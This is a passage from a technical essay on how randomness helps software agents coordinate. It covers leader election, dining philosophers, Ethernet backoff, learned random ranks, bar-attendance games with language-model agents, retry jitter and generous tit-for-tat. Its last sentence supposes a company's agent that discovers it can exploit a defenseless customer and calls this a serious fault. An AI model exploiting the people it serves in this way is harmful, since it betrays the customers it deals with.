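Itai and Rodeh also give a version for processors without a common clock. In each round, every active processor picks 0 or 1 at random and sends its choice to the next active one. A processor drops out if it picked 0 and the active processor before it picked 1, which happens a quarter of the time. At least one processor always survives, because a processor can drop out only if another picked 1, and any processor that picks 1 stays in for that round. After enough rounds, each survivor sends a counter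 around the ring to check whether it is the only one left, and the processors start again if it isn't.

These algorithms never elect two leaders. They could run forever, since every phase might produce no candidates, but this has probability zero and the average running time is finite.

This guarantee depends on knowing the size of the ring. Itai and Rodeh prove that if the processors don't know the size, no algorithm that always stops can find it with a fixed chance of success, however small, that holds for every ring. In a long enough ring, some stretch of processors will almost certainly draw the numbers that would make a small ring stop, and those processors will then stop with the wrong answer. A rough size is enough to avoid this. If the processors know that the size is at least *N* and less than 2*N*, they can elect a leader and be certain that there is only one. The designer of a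 changing population of software agents should therefore keep at least a rough count of how many are running, even if nobody can keep a full list.

### Sharing forks without a fixed order

The dining philosophers can also escape deadlock with random draws. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, first prove that identical deterministic diners cannot. In their proof, a scheduler lets the diners act one at a time, in order around the table. Diners in the same state all reach for the same side, so only one diner touches each fork in any one round. Going first therefore gives no advantage, because each diner finds its fork in the same condition as the others found theirs. By the end of the round, all the diners are in the same state again.

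Their solution gives each diner a coin. A hungry diner does the following:

1. It picks left or right at random.
2. It waits until the fork on that side is free and takes it.
3. If the other fork is free, it takes that too, eats, and puts both down.
4. If the other fork is in use, it puts the first one down and returns to step 1.

If five diners start together, all five end up with one fork each only if they all pick the same side, which happens one time in sixteen. Even then they aren't stuck, because each puts its fork down and picks a side at random again. Putting the fork down matters as much as picking at random, because the diners that stalled while taking turns in *DPBench* had kept holding their forks.

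Lehmann and Rabin prove that deadlock has probability zero. Their proof relies on cases where one diner has picked left and the neighbor on its right has picked right, so the fork between them is the second choice of both. Whenever this happens in a would-be deadlock, there is at least an even chance that one of the two will eat within their next two draws. Deadlock would require this to happen over and over without anyone eating, which has probability zero.

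The result holds even if a hostile scheduler decides who moves next and sees every past draw, as long as it doesn't know future draws and keeps giving every diner turns. In *Randomized Dining Philosophers Without Fairness Assumption*, Duflot, Fribourg and Picaronny modify the algorithm so that it no longer needs this last condition. Herescu and Palamidessi (2001), in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, show that Lehmann and Rabin's algorithms, designed for a circular table, fail when diners and forks can be connected in any pattern. They propose an alternative based on random priorities. Software agents rarely share their files and tools in a circle, so a designer can't assume that the original proof covers them.

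A guarantee that holds with probability one sets no deadline. The diners could all pick left ten times in a row, which is unlikely, or even forever, which is possible but has probability zero. An engineer who needs an answer within a second needs to know the chance that the agents will still be stuck by then.

The guarantee also applies only to the table as a whole. If one diner is hungry, some diner will eat, but it may not be the same one. Lehmann and Rabin show that a scheduler can, with probability one, starve every diner except one. It might starve a diner by giving it turns only while a neighbor is eating. The same thing can happen without a hostile scheduler, if a slow agent always checks for a file just after a faster one has taken it again.

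In their remedy, the "courteous" version, each diner signals to its neighbors when it is hungry, and each pair of neighbors records which of them ate last. A diner may not take a fork as its first if the neighbor who shares that fork is hungry and the diner was the last of the two to eat. The coin still breaks ties, and this rule makes the outcome fair by ensuring that every hungry diner eventually eats with probability one.

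Designers should be cautious about inventing protocols of this kind. Lehmann and Rabin describe their published proof as "hopefully correct" and say it came after a series of wrong ones.

### Backing off after a collision

Ethernet, the standard for local computer networks, originally used random waiting to share one cable among many machines. *Ethernet* (Metcalfe and Boggs, 1976) describes the first version, which connected a hundred machines along a kilometer of cable. A machine listens before it sends and holds back while another is sending. If two start at the same moment, their data packets collide, both stop, and each waits a random time before trying again. The average wait doubles after every collision, a method called binary exponential backoff.

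Doubling lets the machines adjust to the number of machines waiting, which they can't observe directly. If *Q* machines are waiting, the best rule is for each to send with probability 1/*Q* in each time slot, as in Itai and Rodeh's election. With ten machines, exactly one sends in 39% of slots. Repeated collisions are a sign that *Q* is large, so each collision makes the machines less likely to send.

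Metcalfe and Boggs also calculated how much of the cable's capacity the method wastes. A slot only needs to be long enough to detect a collision. With ten machines always waiting to send, the cable carries good data 98% of the time when packets are 4,096 bits long, but only 39% of the time when they are 48 bits long and last about one slot. Random waiting therefore wastes little when agents discover a conflict before they have done much work. Two coding agents that find out only at the end that they rewrote the same file have wasted the whole job.

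Metcalfe and Boggs promise only that Ethernet packets arrive with high probability, and they leave it to the sending and receiving machines to check. In the later Ethernet standard, a machine reports an error after 16 failed attempts to send a packet.

When new messages keep arriving at random on a channel and each backs off independently, binary exponential backoff is unstable at any arrival rate above zero, meaning that unsent messages build up without limit. David Aldous proved this in 1987 and conjectured that the same is true of every rule that sets a message's chance of sending by its number of past collisions. *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols* (Goldberg and Lapinskas, 2026) proves his conjecture, so making messages wait longer after each collision does not prevent this buildup.

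Real networks survive because they differ from this model. Ethernet machines queue their messages and drop some packets. *Instability of backoff protocols with arbitrary arrival rates* (2022) notes that stable backoff rules exist when a fixed set of processors each has a queue, and that Google Drive and Amazon's cloud service AWS tell users to back off exponentially at busy times. A system that launches a new agent for every request is closer to the unstable model than a fixed team of agents working through their own queues, so it needs to limit how many agents it launches or let some of them give up.

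Backoff can also let one machine capture the cable and starve the others, as Molle (1994) explains in *A New Binary Logarithmic Arbitration Method for Ethernet*. A machine that transmits successfully resets its collision count to zero, while the machines that lost to it keep theirs. If they collide again, the winner draws its wait from a shorter range than the others, so it is likely to win again.

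An exercise in *Ethernet*, by the lecturer Michael May (2026), lets readers work out the odds for two machines that collide again just after machine A has won. A waits 0 or 1 slots, while B waits between 0 and 3. A wins with probability 5/8 and B with probability 1/8; otherwise they tie and collide again. If A wins, B waits between 0 and 7 slots after the next collision, and A's advantage grows from 5:1 to 13:1. After another win it is 29:1. A may keep winning until it has nothing left to send.

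Most packets therefore go out immediately, while a few wait extremely long. An average delay would hide this, so tests of such a system should also measure the longest waits. Capture has some benefit, because a machine that sends several packets in a row contends for the cable only once. Molle estimates that runs of four packets raise the cable's capacity for the shortest packets from 37% to 70%. He proposes a modified backoff rule that removes the unfairness and still works alongside existing Ethernet equipment.

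### Training agents to use random ranks

Patil and colleagues have built the announce-and-rank method into a neural network for cooperative reinforcement learning, in which a team of agents learns by trial and error from a shared reward. Developers commonly give every agent a copy of the same network because this makes training more efficient. But in a symmetrical situation, the copies all assign the same probabilities to the same actions.

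Diamond Attention changes the network's attention, the component that sets how much weight each input gets. At every time step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1, broadcasts it, and ignores every teammate whose number is lower than its own. If three agents draw 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the first ignores both teammates, the second takes account of the first, and the third takes account of both. All three still take account of the whole task. They act simultaneously, so lower-ranked agents see what higher-ranked ones observe but not what they are about to do. No agent stays top-ranked for long because the numbers are redrawn at every step.

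The simplest test is the XOR game, which extends the charging-bay problem to larger teams that must all choose different actions. These are the success rates when the agents sample their actions from the probabilities they have learned:

| Method | Two agents, two actions | Three agents, three actions | Trained with two agents, run with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond Attention | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
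| MAT | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Six other methods | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Diamond Attention without the rank mask | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Diamond Attention with dropout instead | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The scores of 0.5 and 0.22 are what independent random choice achieves, although Patil and colleagues call the other methods deterministic. Those six methods scored zero when the agents always took their most likely action. Sampling already gave their agents private randomness, so the gain from 0.5 to 1.0 comes from announcing the draws and ranking them.

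MAT does equally well in the first two tests by having its agents decide one after another in a fixed order, with each agent seeing the earlier choices. Patil and colleagues object that agents without IDs have no way to agree on such an order. They don't claim that their own method does better where an order already exists.

The last column shows that a Diamond Attention team trained with two agents failed every time when run with three, which is worse than chance. The network had probably learned two roles and gave one of them to two agents.

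The design worked better with new team sizes in tasks where agents move around. After training with four agents, it worked with two to eight, both when the agents had to spread out over landmarks and when they collected food. In the food task, however, the version without ranks did about as well. Food kept reappearing at random places, so the agents saw different things and already had a reason to act differently.

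The ranks mattered more in SMACLite, a simplified version of battles from the video game *StarCraft*. Patil and colleagues trained teams on one battle and tested them on a larger one without further training.

| Method | Win rate in the training battle | Win rate in the larger battle |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond Attention | 83.2% | 49.7% |
| Without the rank mask | 100% | 0% |
| With dropout instead | 100% | 0% |

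Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, adds noise without ranking the agents. Patil and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the ordering and not from the randomness as such. The comparison shows that noise alone isn't enough, but not that the order has to be random, because they didn't test the same network with fixed ranks. That version might have transferred to the larger battle as well.

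The ranks also seem to hurt performance in training, since Diamond Attention lost 17% of its training battles and the versions without ranks lost none. Patil and colleagues partly blame a change they made to the network's output layer so that it could handle more enemies. If the two other versions had the same change, as the comparison implies, the ranks caused the losses. The researchers also suggest that the network was learning a more general solution, which made it worse at the training battle.

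Learning the XOR game becomes impractical as the team grows. The paper's discussion puts the failure at five agents, but its list of limitations puts it at more than five. The paper reports success only with two and three agents, so the method can't be relied on for five. Learning probably fails because agents start out choosing at random and almost never see a reward to learn from.

A designer who already knows the roles can avoid this problem by writing the rule in ordinary code. If five agents each broadcast a random 32-bit number and take the action that matches their rank, they will fail only about once in 400 million attempts, with no training. Learned ranks are more useful when nobody can say in advance what the roles should be, as in the battles.

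Both versions depend on every agent receiving every number before it acts. Patil and colleagues list this broadcast as a limitation, which is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere in the paper that the system needs no synchronized communication and tolerates delays and failed agents. Suppose two agents draw 0.9 and 0.5, and the first agent's announcement gets lost. Both agents then conclude that they have the highest number, take the same action and collide. Waiting for all the numbers would prevent the collision, but then a single crashed agent could hold up the whole team. A time limit prevents that delay but allows occasional collisions, so the agents also need a way to detect a collision and draw again.

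## Sharing a limited resource by random access

An Ethernet cable carries one packet at a time. Many other resources can serve several agents at once but not all, such as two charging points shared by four delivery robots, or a server that handles 60 requests a second. The number of agents making requests at any moment should then roughly match the number the resource can serve, and it doesn't matter which agents they are.

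### Why a shared forecast fails

The standard model of this problem is named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. They don't communicate, and they know only how many people came in past weeks. If everyone acts on the same forecast, they make it wrong, because they all go when it predicts a quiet night and all stay home when it predicts a crowd.

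In Arthur's simulations, each person got a different random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had been most accurate lately. Attendance varied from week to week but averaged 60. Nothing was random after the rules were assigned, so the differences between people's rules kept them from all going or all staying home together. Arthur left open what would happen if everyone had the same rules, as is nearly the case with several copies of one language model.

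Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, reduced the problem to what researchers now call the minority game. An odd number of players each pick one of two sides, and those on the smaller side win. With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win, so places are wasted whenever the smaller side has fewer than 500. In one experiment, Challet and Zhang repeatedly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best. The waste shrank over time when they slightly altered each copy, but exact copying filled the population with clones and made the number of players on each side swing wildly.

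Randomness can partly make up for a lack of diversity in players' strategies. Players who remember only a few past rounds crowd onto the same strategies and waste more places than they would by tossing coins. According to *Stochastic strategies in the Minority Game*, letting these players choose among their strategies at random can reduce the swings in how many pick each option below the coin-toss level.

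In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5 7B play the bar game for 20 rounds. Each agent earned 10 for going if at most six went, −2 for going if more did, and 1 for staying home. Every agent learned the previous round's attendance. The group's total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less, averaged 192. When every agent could also see what each of the others had done, it fell to 125, slightly less than the 128 they would have earned by always staying home.

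Both scores are poor. Under the same payoffs, ten agents that each tossed a fair coin would average about 510, and sending exactly six agents every round would earn 821. However, the agents were told in the prompt that going was usually the better choice, and Ilami and Heydari had tuned the game so that attendance would swing. A neutral prompt might have produced better scores.

### Requesting with probability *C*/*N*

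Agents can avoid forecasting by requesting at random. Suppose *N* agents share a resource with *C* units, and each independently requests one unit with probability *p*. Average demand is then *Np*, which equals *C* when *p* = *C*/*N*. Mori and Johnson (2026) call this choice of *p* capacity matching in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*.

Demand still varies around that average, and an overload happens whenever it exceeds *C*. With four agents and two units, *p* is 0.5, and an overload happens when three or four agents request a unit. The probability of exactly three requests is 4 × (1/2)⁴ and the probability of four is (1/2)⁴, so the probability of an overload is 5/16, or 31.25%.

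A designer can make an overload less likely by lowering the probability that each agent requests access. The downside of doing so depends on how the service handles an overload. Some services crash and serve nobody, while others fill as many requests as they can and refuse the rest.

| Rule for four agents and two units | Average demand | Overload | Units delivered if an overload serves nobody | Units delivered if the excess is refused |
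|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request with probability 0.5 | 2.0 | 31.25% | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Request with probability 0.4 | 1.6 | 17.9% | 1.04 | 1.40 |
| Request with probability 0.3 | 1.2 | 8.4% | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| Rota | 2.0 | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.4 therefore gets slightly more work done if overloads crash the service, but about 14% less if the service only rejects the excess.

Setting the access probability slightly below *C*/*N* reduces overloads more in large groups, because random variation in demand is smaller relative to the total. With 100 agents and 60 units, *C*/*N* is 0.6, and agents using that probability overload the resource in about 46% of rounds. Lowering the probability to 0.5 reduces average demand from 60 to 50 units and overloads to under 2% of rounds.

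This depends on the agents drawing independently. Mori and Johnson show that if every pair of agents' choices has correlation *ρ*, the variance of demand is

*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

With 100 agents, a correlation of only 0.05 makes the variance almost six times as large. In the example with *p* = 0.5, overloads would then occur in roughly one round in five instead of one in fifty.

The agents also need to know *N*, the number of agents sharing the resource. If two more join a group of four that shares two units, and every agent keeps requesting a unit with probability 0.5, the overload rate rises from 31% to 66%.

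Finally, the rule isn't generally an equilibrium. Suppose nobody is served when requests exceed capacity. In the group of four, an agent that follows the rule gets a unit in a quarter of rounds, but it would get one in half of them if it requested every time while the others kept to 0.5. Every agent has the same incentive, and if they all request every time, none of them gets anything. A designer who controls every agent can set the probability. When the agents belong to different companies, the resource has to limit how often each may request.

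### Taking turns

A rota does better on every measure in the table. Agents 1 and 2 request in odd rounds and agents 3 and 4 in even rounds, so both units are always in use and nobody waits more than one round. Under the random rule with *p* = 0.5, if nobody gets a unit when more than two agents request one, an agent has about a 6% chance of going ten rounds without a unit.

A rota works only if the agents are numbered, share a count of rounds and stay the same from round to round. When an agent leaves, its turns go unused until somebody rewrites the schedule, and a newcomer has no turn at all. A rota also reserves units of the resource for agents that may not need them at the time. Random access suits agents that come and go or need the resource only occasionally, as long as the designer can estimate how many will want it at once.

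Agents that see how many requests were made last time can do much better by using that number than by tossing a fresh coin each time. *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games* (Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti, 2011) describes a rule of this kind for people choosing between two restaurants every evening. Those who picked the less crowded restaurant go back to it, and the others switch with a small probability, chosen so that about enough of them move to even out the two crowds.

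For example, suppose 2,001 people split 1,026 to 975 between two restaurants. An even split would be 1,001 to 1,000, so about 25 people should move, and each of the 1,026 switches with a probability of about 2.5%. The number who switch will typically differ from 25 by about five, and the next evening's correction will reduce the error to about two. If everyone instead tossed a coin every evening, the split would typically be off by about 22. While the split is uneven, nobody gains by breaking the rule. Dhar and colleagues choose the probability so that people in the crowded restaurant do equally well by staying or switching, while those in the other one do better by staying.

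Once the split is as even as possible, no places go to waste, but if everybody stays put, the same 1,000 people win every evening and the other 1,001 never do. Dhar and colleagues have everyone switch with a small probability whenever the split gets this even, which shares out the wins but makes the split uneven again for a while. *AI-Farol* (2026) cites a similar result for the original bar problem, whose equilibria are all either unfair or inefficient. A rota can be both fair and efficient, and agents can sometimes reach one by randomizing. In a related game that Dhar and colleagues mention, with as many one-seat restaurants as diners, a random strategy soon leads the diners to visit the restaurants in a cycle.

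### Language models against the random rule

Mori and Johnson, of George Washington University, compared language models with the *C*/*N* rule. In 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, groups of three or four agents shared one or two units. The agents knew *N*, *C* and the demand in recent rounds. An agent earned 1 point for requesting a unit when demand stayed within capacity or for holding back when demand exceeded it, and lost 1 point otherwise. Most agents also had a personality, such as "optimist" or "risk-averse".

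With four agents and two units, groups of smaller models overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds and groups of larger models in 72.5%, compared with 31.25% under the random rule. The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

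Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the comparison between model sizes isn't controlled. Group size, capacity, model size, personalities and the method of adding randomness all varied across the runs, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the overload rates. Personality clearly matters, since groups of three larger models sharing one unit overloaded it in 25% of rounds when all the agents were risk-averse and 89% when all were optimists, compared with 25.9% under the random rule.

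The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. When four agents share two units, every overload involves at least three of them, so a 72.5% overload rate means that the average agent contributed to overloads in at least 54% of rounds. But Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent experiments with larger models in a category whose members did so in only 21% of rounds on average. If these are the same runs, the two figures can't both be right.

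The 31.25% baseline is also demanding because the prompt told the agents to maximize their own points, and requesting with probability *C*/*N* does not do that. Under these payoffs, in the equilibrium where all four agents use the same probability, each requests about 65% of the time and the overload rate is 57%. The smaller models therefore did about as well as selfish agents would in that equilibrium, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

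The agents requested the resource too often, though Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads mainly to models that reason alike and so act in unison. Synchronization alone can't explain why two units were overloaded 72.5% of the time. Each overload takes at least three requests, so average demand must have been at least 2.2, which is above the capacity of two. The all-optimist groups didn't need to be synchronized either, since three independent agents that each requested 80% of the time would overload a capacity of one unit in 90% of rounds.

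Mori and Johnson compared two ways of adding randomness: flipping an agent's final decision with probability 0.15, and sampling the model's answer at a temperature of 0.7. They report that flipping kept decisions more random, but give no figures. The comparison is also confounded by temperature, because the runs with flipping used the models' defaults, which were 1.0 for GPT and Claude.

Flipping also doesn't correct the average request rate. An agent that always wants to request still does so 85% of the time after flipping, and four such agents sharing two units would overload them in 89% of rounds. Replacing the decision with a random draw works better. Mori and Johnson suggest letting the language model set the probability and having ordinary code make the draw.

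### When the resource is plentiful

A follow-up study, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), varied the scarcity of the resource by having seven agents share between one and six units. The agents ran on GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models, which are several years old and tiny, at 124 to 410 million parameters. Johnson chose these models to represent devices that run a model locally without a reliable internet connection.

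Each model predicted the next digit from a list of recent demand figures, without reasoning about the problem. Separate code turned the prediction into a probability that demand would stay within capacity, then used a weighted coin toss based on that probability to decide whether the agent made a request. In the more complex versions, agents learned whether to follow or oppose their model's prediction, and some also formed groups with similar agents. Johnson compared all these with agents that made requests independently with probability *C*/*N*.

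When units were scarce, the independent coin tosses produced the fewest overloads. With one unit for seven agents, the version with groups overloaded it 91.5% of the time, while the *C*/*N* rule would overload it 26% of the time. The advantage disappeared at a capacity ratio, *C*/*N*, of about 0.5. Above 0.6, the most elaborate agents almost never caused an overload.

Factors other than chance contribute to both halves of this result. The coin tossers' request probability was based on *C* and *N*, which the model agents didn't know, so part of the coin tossers' advantage under scarcity may come from better information. When units were plentiful, the model agents' demand stayed at around three or four units instead of rising to use the extra capacity. With five units, coin tossers following *C*/*N* request with probability 5/7 and overload the resource 36% of the time. If they requested with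 probability 0.5, for an average demand of 3.5, they would overload it only 6% of the time.

For a city with seven electric cars, Johnson recommends running identical, cheap software in every car if there are two charging stations, but investing in diverse models and learning if there are five. The calculation for five units suggests first trying a lower request probability, which would be cheaper and would prevent most of the overloads but leave some stations idle.

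### Random delays before retrying

Cloud services have long used randomness to spread out requests. When a server fails briefly, all the programs using it notice at about the same time. If they wait equally long before retrying, they all come back together, even if they lengthen the wait after every failure, as Ethernet machines do. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide for engineers in the Amazon Builders' Library, recommends adding a random amount, called jitter, to each wait. Brooker notes in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* that most of Amazon's cloud software development kits now support this.

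If a thousand agents all call a server at midnight, it gets a thousand requests in one second. If each agent first waits a random time of up to a minute, the server gets about 17 requests a second on average and rarely more than 30. This delays each request by an average of 30 seconds. Amazon's engineers found that spreading out regular jobs this way let them do the same work with less server capacity.

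An outage at Google on June 12, 2025 shows how leaving out jitter can slow recovery. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2025), a policy change triggered a fault that crashed Service Control, the system that checks customers' quotas. Most regions recovered within two hours, according to Cyber Security News. In the large us-central1 region, so many Service Control tasks restarted together that they overloaded the database they all depended on. Google attributed this to a lack of randomized backoff in its report, which Ventrata reproduces on its status page. Engineers had to limit how quickly tasks could start, and the region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. The region's size may also have slowed the recovery, so jitter might not have saved all of the extra time.

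Jitter spreads requests out but doesn't reduce their number. In the Amazon guide's example, a request passes through five layers of software, each of which tries three times. If the database at the bottom starts failing, its load can rise 243-fold (3⁵). Requests multiply in the same way when an AI agent retries a tool that itself retries a web service. Amazon usually retries at only one layer and limits the number of attempts.

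For scheduled jobs, Amazon's engineers give each machine a different fixed delay instead of drawing a new random one each time. This spreads the load just as well. If the jobs still overload something, they do so in the same pattern every time, which makes the cause easier to find than if the overloads were random.

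## Cooperating at random to end retaliation and endless mutual prediction

Agents caught in a cycle of retaliation need to answer hostility with cooperation often enough to end the cycle, but not so often that hostility becomes worthwhile. They can do this by choosing at random whether to cooperate. Random delays help agents that only need to keep out of one another's way, but here they would only postpone the next hostile move, because each agent is responding to the other. Cooperating at random can also break the loop that arises when each agent tries to predict the other before acting, and neither can finish until the other has.

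### How one mistake traps two tit-for-tat players

Tit-for-tat is the best-known rule for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous by winning two tournaments, run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which computer programs played the game against one another.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the code of the 63 original entries and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns, and 31% went to an entry that behaves much like it but has extra rules for escaping mutual defection and alternating defections. Those rules gave little advantage in such a cooperative field, where every move went through as intended. Knight and colleagues conclude that the original tournament was especially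 favorable to tit-for-tat, and that several lesser-known entries do well when moves sometimes go wrong.

The tournament used these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Unlike Aumann's payoffs, these make steady cooperation, at 3 a round, better than taking turns to defect, which averages 2.5.

Suppose two tit-for-tat agents have been cooperating, and A then defects by mistake, perhaps because a request timed out.

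| Round | 1 (A's mistake) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | defects | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| **B** | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects | cooperates |

In round 2, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. They then swap roles every round until one of them makes another mistake. If the agent due to defect cooperates by mistake, both keep cooperating, and if the agent due to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting. In either case, the next mistake restarts the alternation.

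When all these mistakes are equally likely, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation. Each agent's long-run average score is therefore ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 + ½ × 2.5 = 2.25.

The error rate doesn't appear in this calculation. If one move in a thousand goes wrong instead of one in ten, the agents take longer to fall into their first feud, but also longer to get out. Molander (1985) pointed out in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat's performance drops drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. So if the agents keep dealing with each other, more reliable software only delays the problem.

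### Forgiving one defection in three

Molander's remedy adds some unconditional generosity. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability *q* after a defection. A larger *q* ends feuds sooner, but if *q* is too large, an opponent can profit by defecting on purpose.

We can find the limit by considering an opponent that knows the rule. The rule responds only to the opponent's last move, so the opponent's long-run average payoff can't exceed what the best of three plans would earn.

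| Opponent's plan | Long-run average | No better than cooperating if |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | |
| Always defect | 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* | *q* ≤ 1/2 |
| Defect every other round | (5 + 3*q*)/2 | *q* ≤ 1/3 |

The third plan sets the limit on *q*. In the rounds when the opponent defects, it earns 5, because the generous player is returning its cooperation from the previous round. In the rounds between, the opponent cooperates and earns 3 if the generous player forgives and 0 if not. The opponent's average over the two kinds of round is 3 when *q* is one third.

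At that setting, an agent that always defects averages 1 + 4/3, or about 2.33, which is less than a cooperator gets. An agent that defects every other round does as well as a cooperator, so a designer can make every kind of defection unprofitable by setting *q* slightly below one third.

The same reasoning works for other payoffs. Let *T* be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff for mutual defection and *S* the payoff for cooperating against a defector. The highest safe *q* is the smaller of 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*). In the first expression, *T* − *R* is what an agent gains by defecting once without provocation, and *R* − *S* is what it loses when the other agent retaliates once. A designer who can estimate those two amounts can make a good first guess at how forgiving the agent can be.

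With *q* at one third, each defection provokes another with probability 2/3. One mistake therefore leads to an average of 2 further defections (2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + … = 2). If 1% of moves go wrong, two generous players average about 2.97 points each per round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

According to the philosopher Grim, the biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that generous tit-for-tat eventually prevails over tit-for-tat in evolutionary simulations with random errors.

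### When forgiveness invites exploitation

If *q* is too high, a defector gains instead of losing. With *q* at one half, an opponent that always defects averages 3, the same as a cooperator, and one that defects every other round averages 3.25.

The highest safe *q* is lower in short relationships. An opponent gains from defecting now but risks retaliation only in the next round, which may never come. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, the highest safe *q* falls from 33% to about 26%, and if the chance is one in three, it falls to zero. An agent that meets a stream of strangers for one or two rounds each shouldn't forgive at all unless it can learn how each stranger treated others.

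Forgiveness also loses the agent points when its opponent really is hostile. Against constant defection, a generous player averages 0.67 points per round, while a tit-for-tat player averages 1. The defector still has no reason to prefer defection, but one that never learns will keep collecting an extra 1.33 points per round. An agent can limit this loss if it stops forgiving an opponent that hasn't cooperated for many rounds.

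If an agent decides whether to forgive by a random draw after each defection, its opponent can't know in advance which defections will go unpunished. A fixed schedule lacks this protection. For example, if an agent retaliates against defections except in every third round, an opponent that knows the schedule can defect only in the round before each exception. In every three rounds, the opponent then earns 5 once and 3 twice, an average of 3.67, while the forgiving agent gets 0 once and 3 twice, an average of 2.

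The agent can publish its probability of forgiving, and doing so may help, since an opponent that knows the odds can see that it gains nothing by defecting. But the individual draws have to stay unpredictable. An opponent that can predict them, for example because it knows the seed, can again save its defections for when the agent will forgive, and average 3.67. Checking that the agent really uses the stated probability is a separate problem for the opponent.

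### Remedies that need no randomness

Other rules recover from mistakes without a random draw. Under contrite tit-for-tat, agents retaliate as usual, but an agent that has defected by mistake accepts one retaliation without answering it. If agent A defects by mistake, agent B defects once in response, A cooperates anyway, and both cooperate again in the following round.

Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov or perfect tit-for-tat, repeats its last move if that move earned a high payoff (3 or 5) and switches if it earned a low one (0 or 1). If both players use this rule and A defects by mistake, A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defecting. Both then earn 1, so both switch and cooperation resumes.

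Tit-for-two-tats is still more patient and defects only after the other agent defects twice in a row. The table compares the rules under the payoffs used here. The second and third columns describe what happens after one mistake when both agents follow the same rule and make no further errors.

| Rule | Further defections after one mistake | Total points the pair loses | What an opponent averages by always defecting | What it averages by defecting every other round |
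|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | One every round | 1 every round | 1 | 2.5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (*q* = 1/3) | 2 on average | 3 on average | 2.33 | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2, in the same round | 5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Contrition recovers quickly and gives defectors nothing extra, but an agent can be contrite only if it knows that it made the mistake. If A's cooperative message gets lost, B records a defection and retaliates. A sees this as an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn. Generous tit-for-tat works whether or not the agent knows whose fault the defection was. A software agent can often find its own failed actions in its log, so a designer can combine the two strategies by making the agent contrite about those errors and generous about other defections.

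Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov using tournaments, simulated populations and theory. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that hadn't adapted to noise, while contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even faster against players that had. So generosity is safer for an agent that will meet unfamiliar agents, and contrition is better for a group whose designer can give every member the same rule.

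Win-stay, lose-shift is weak against constant defection at these payoffs. It cooperates every other round, so the defector earns 5 and 1 in turn and averages 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. The rule works better when defection is less tempting. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) simulated populations of 100 players that copied successful strategies. When cooperating players gave up 20% of the benefit their partners received, win-stay, lose-shift was the most common of 16 deterministic strategies, with a 26% share. When they gave up 60%, its share fell to about 8%, and constant defection became the most common.

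Baek and colleagues also tested whether randomness helped populations cooperate. When players could remember only their partner's last move, randomness helped if cooperating required a small sacrifice, because it made generous tit-for-tat possible. When players could also remember their own last move, randomness didn't help if the sacrifice was small, because the win-stay, lose-shift strategy already worked best, but it could help if the sacrifice was large. An agent with a longer memory therefore has less need to randomize when cooperating requires little sacrifice.

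Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma* treats the rule's exploitation of unconditional cooperators as an advantage. If a mistaken defection against such a partner earns a payoff of 5, the rule keeps defecting. In the evolutionary setting, this stops unconditional cooperators from spreading and then attracting defectors. The same behavior would be a serious fault in a company's agent that discovered by accident that it could exploit a defenseless customer.

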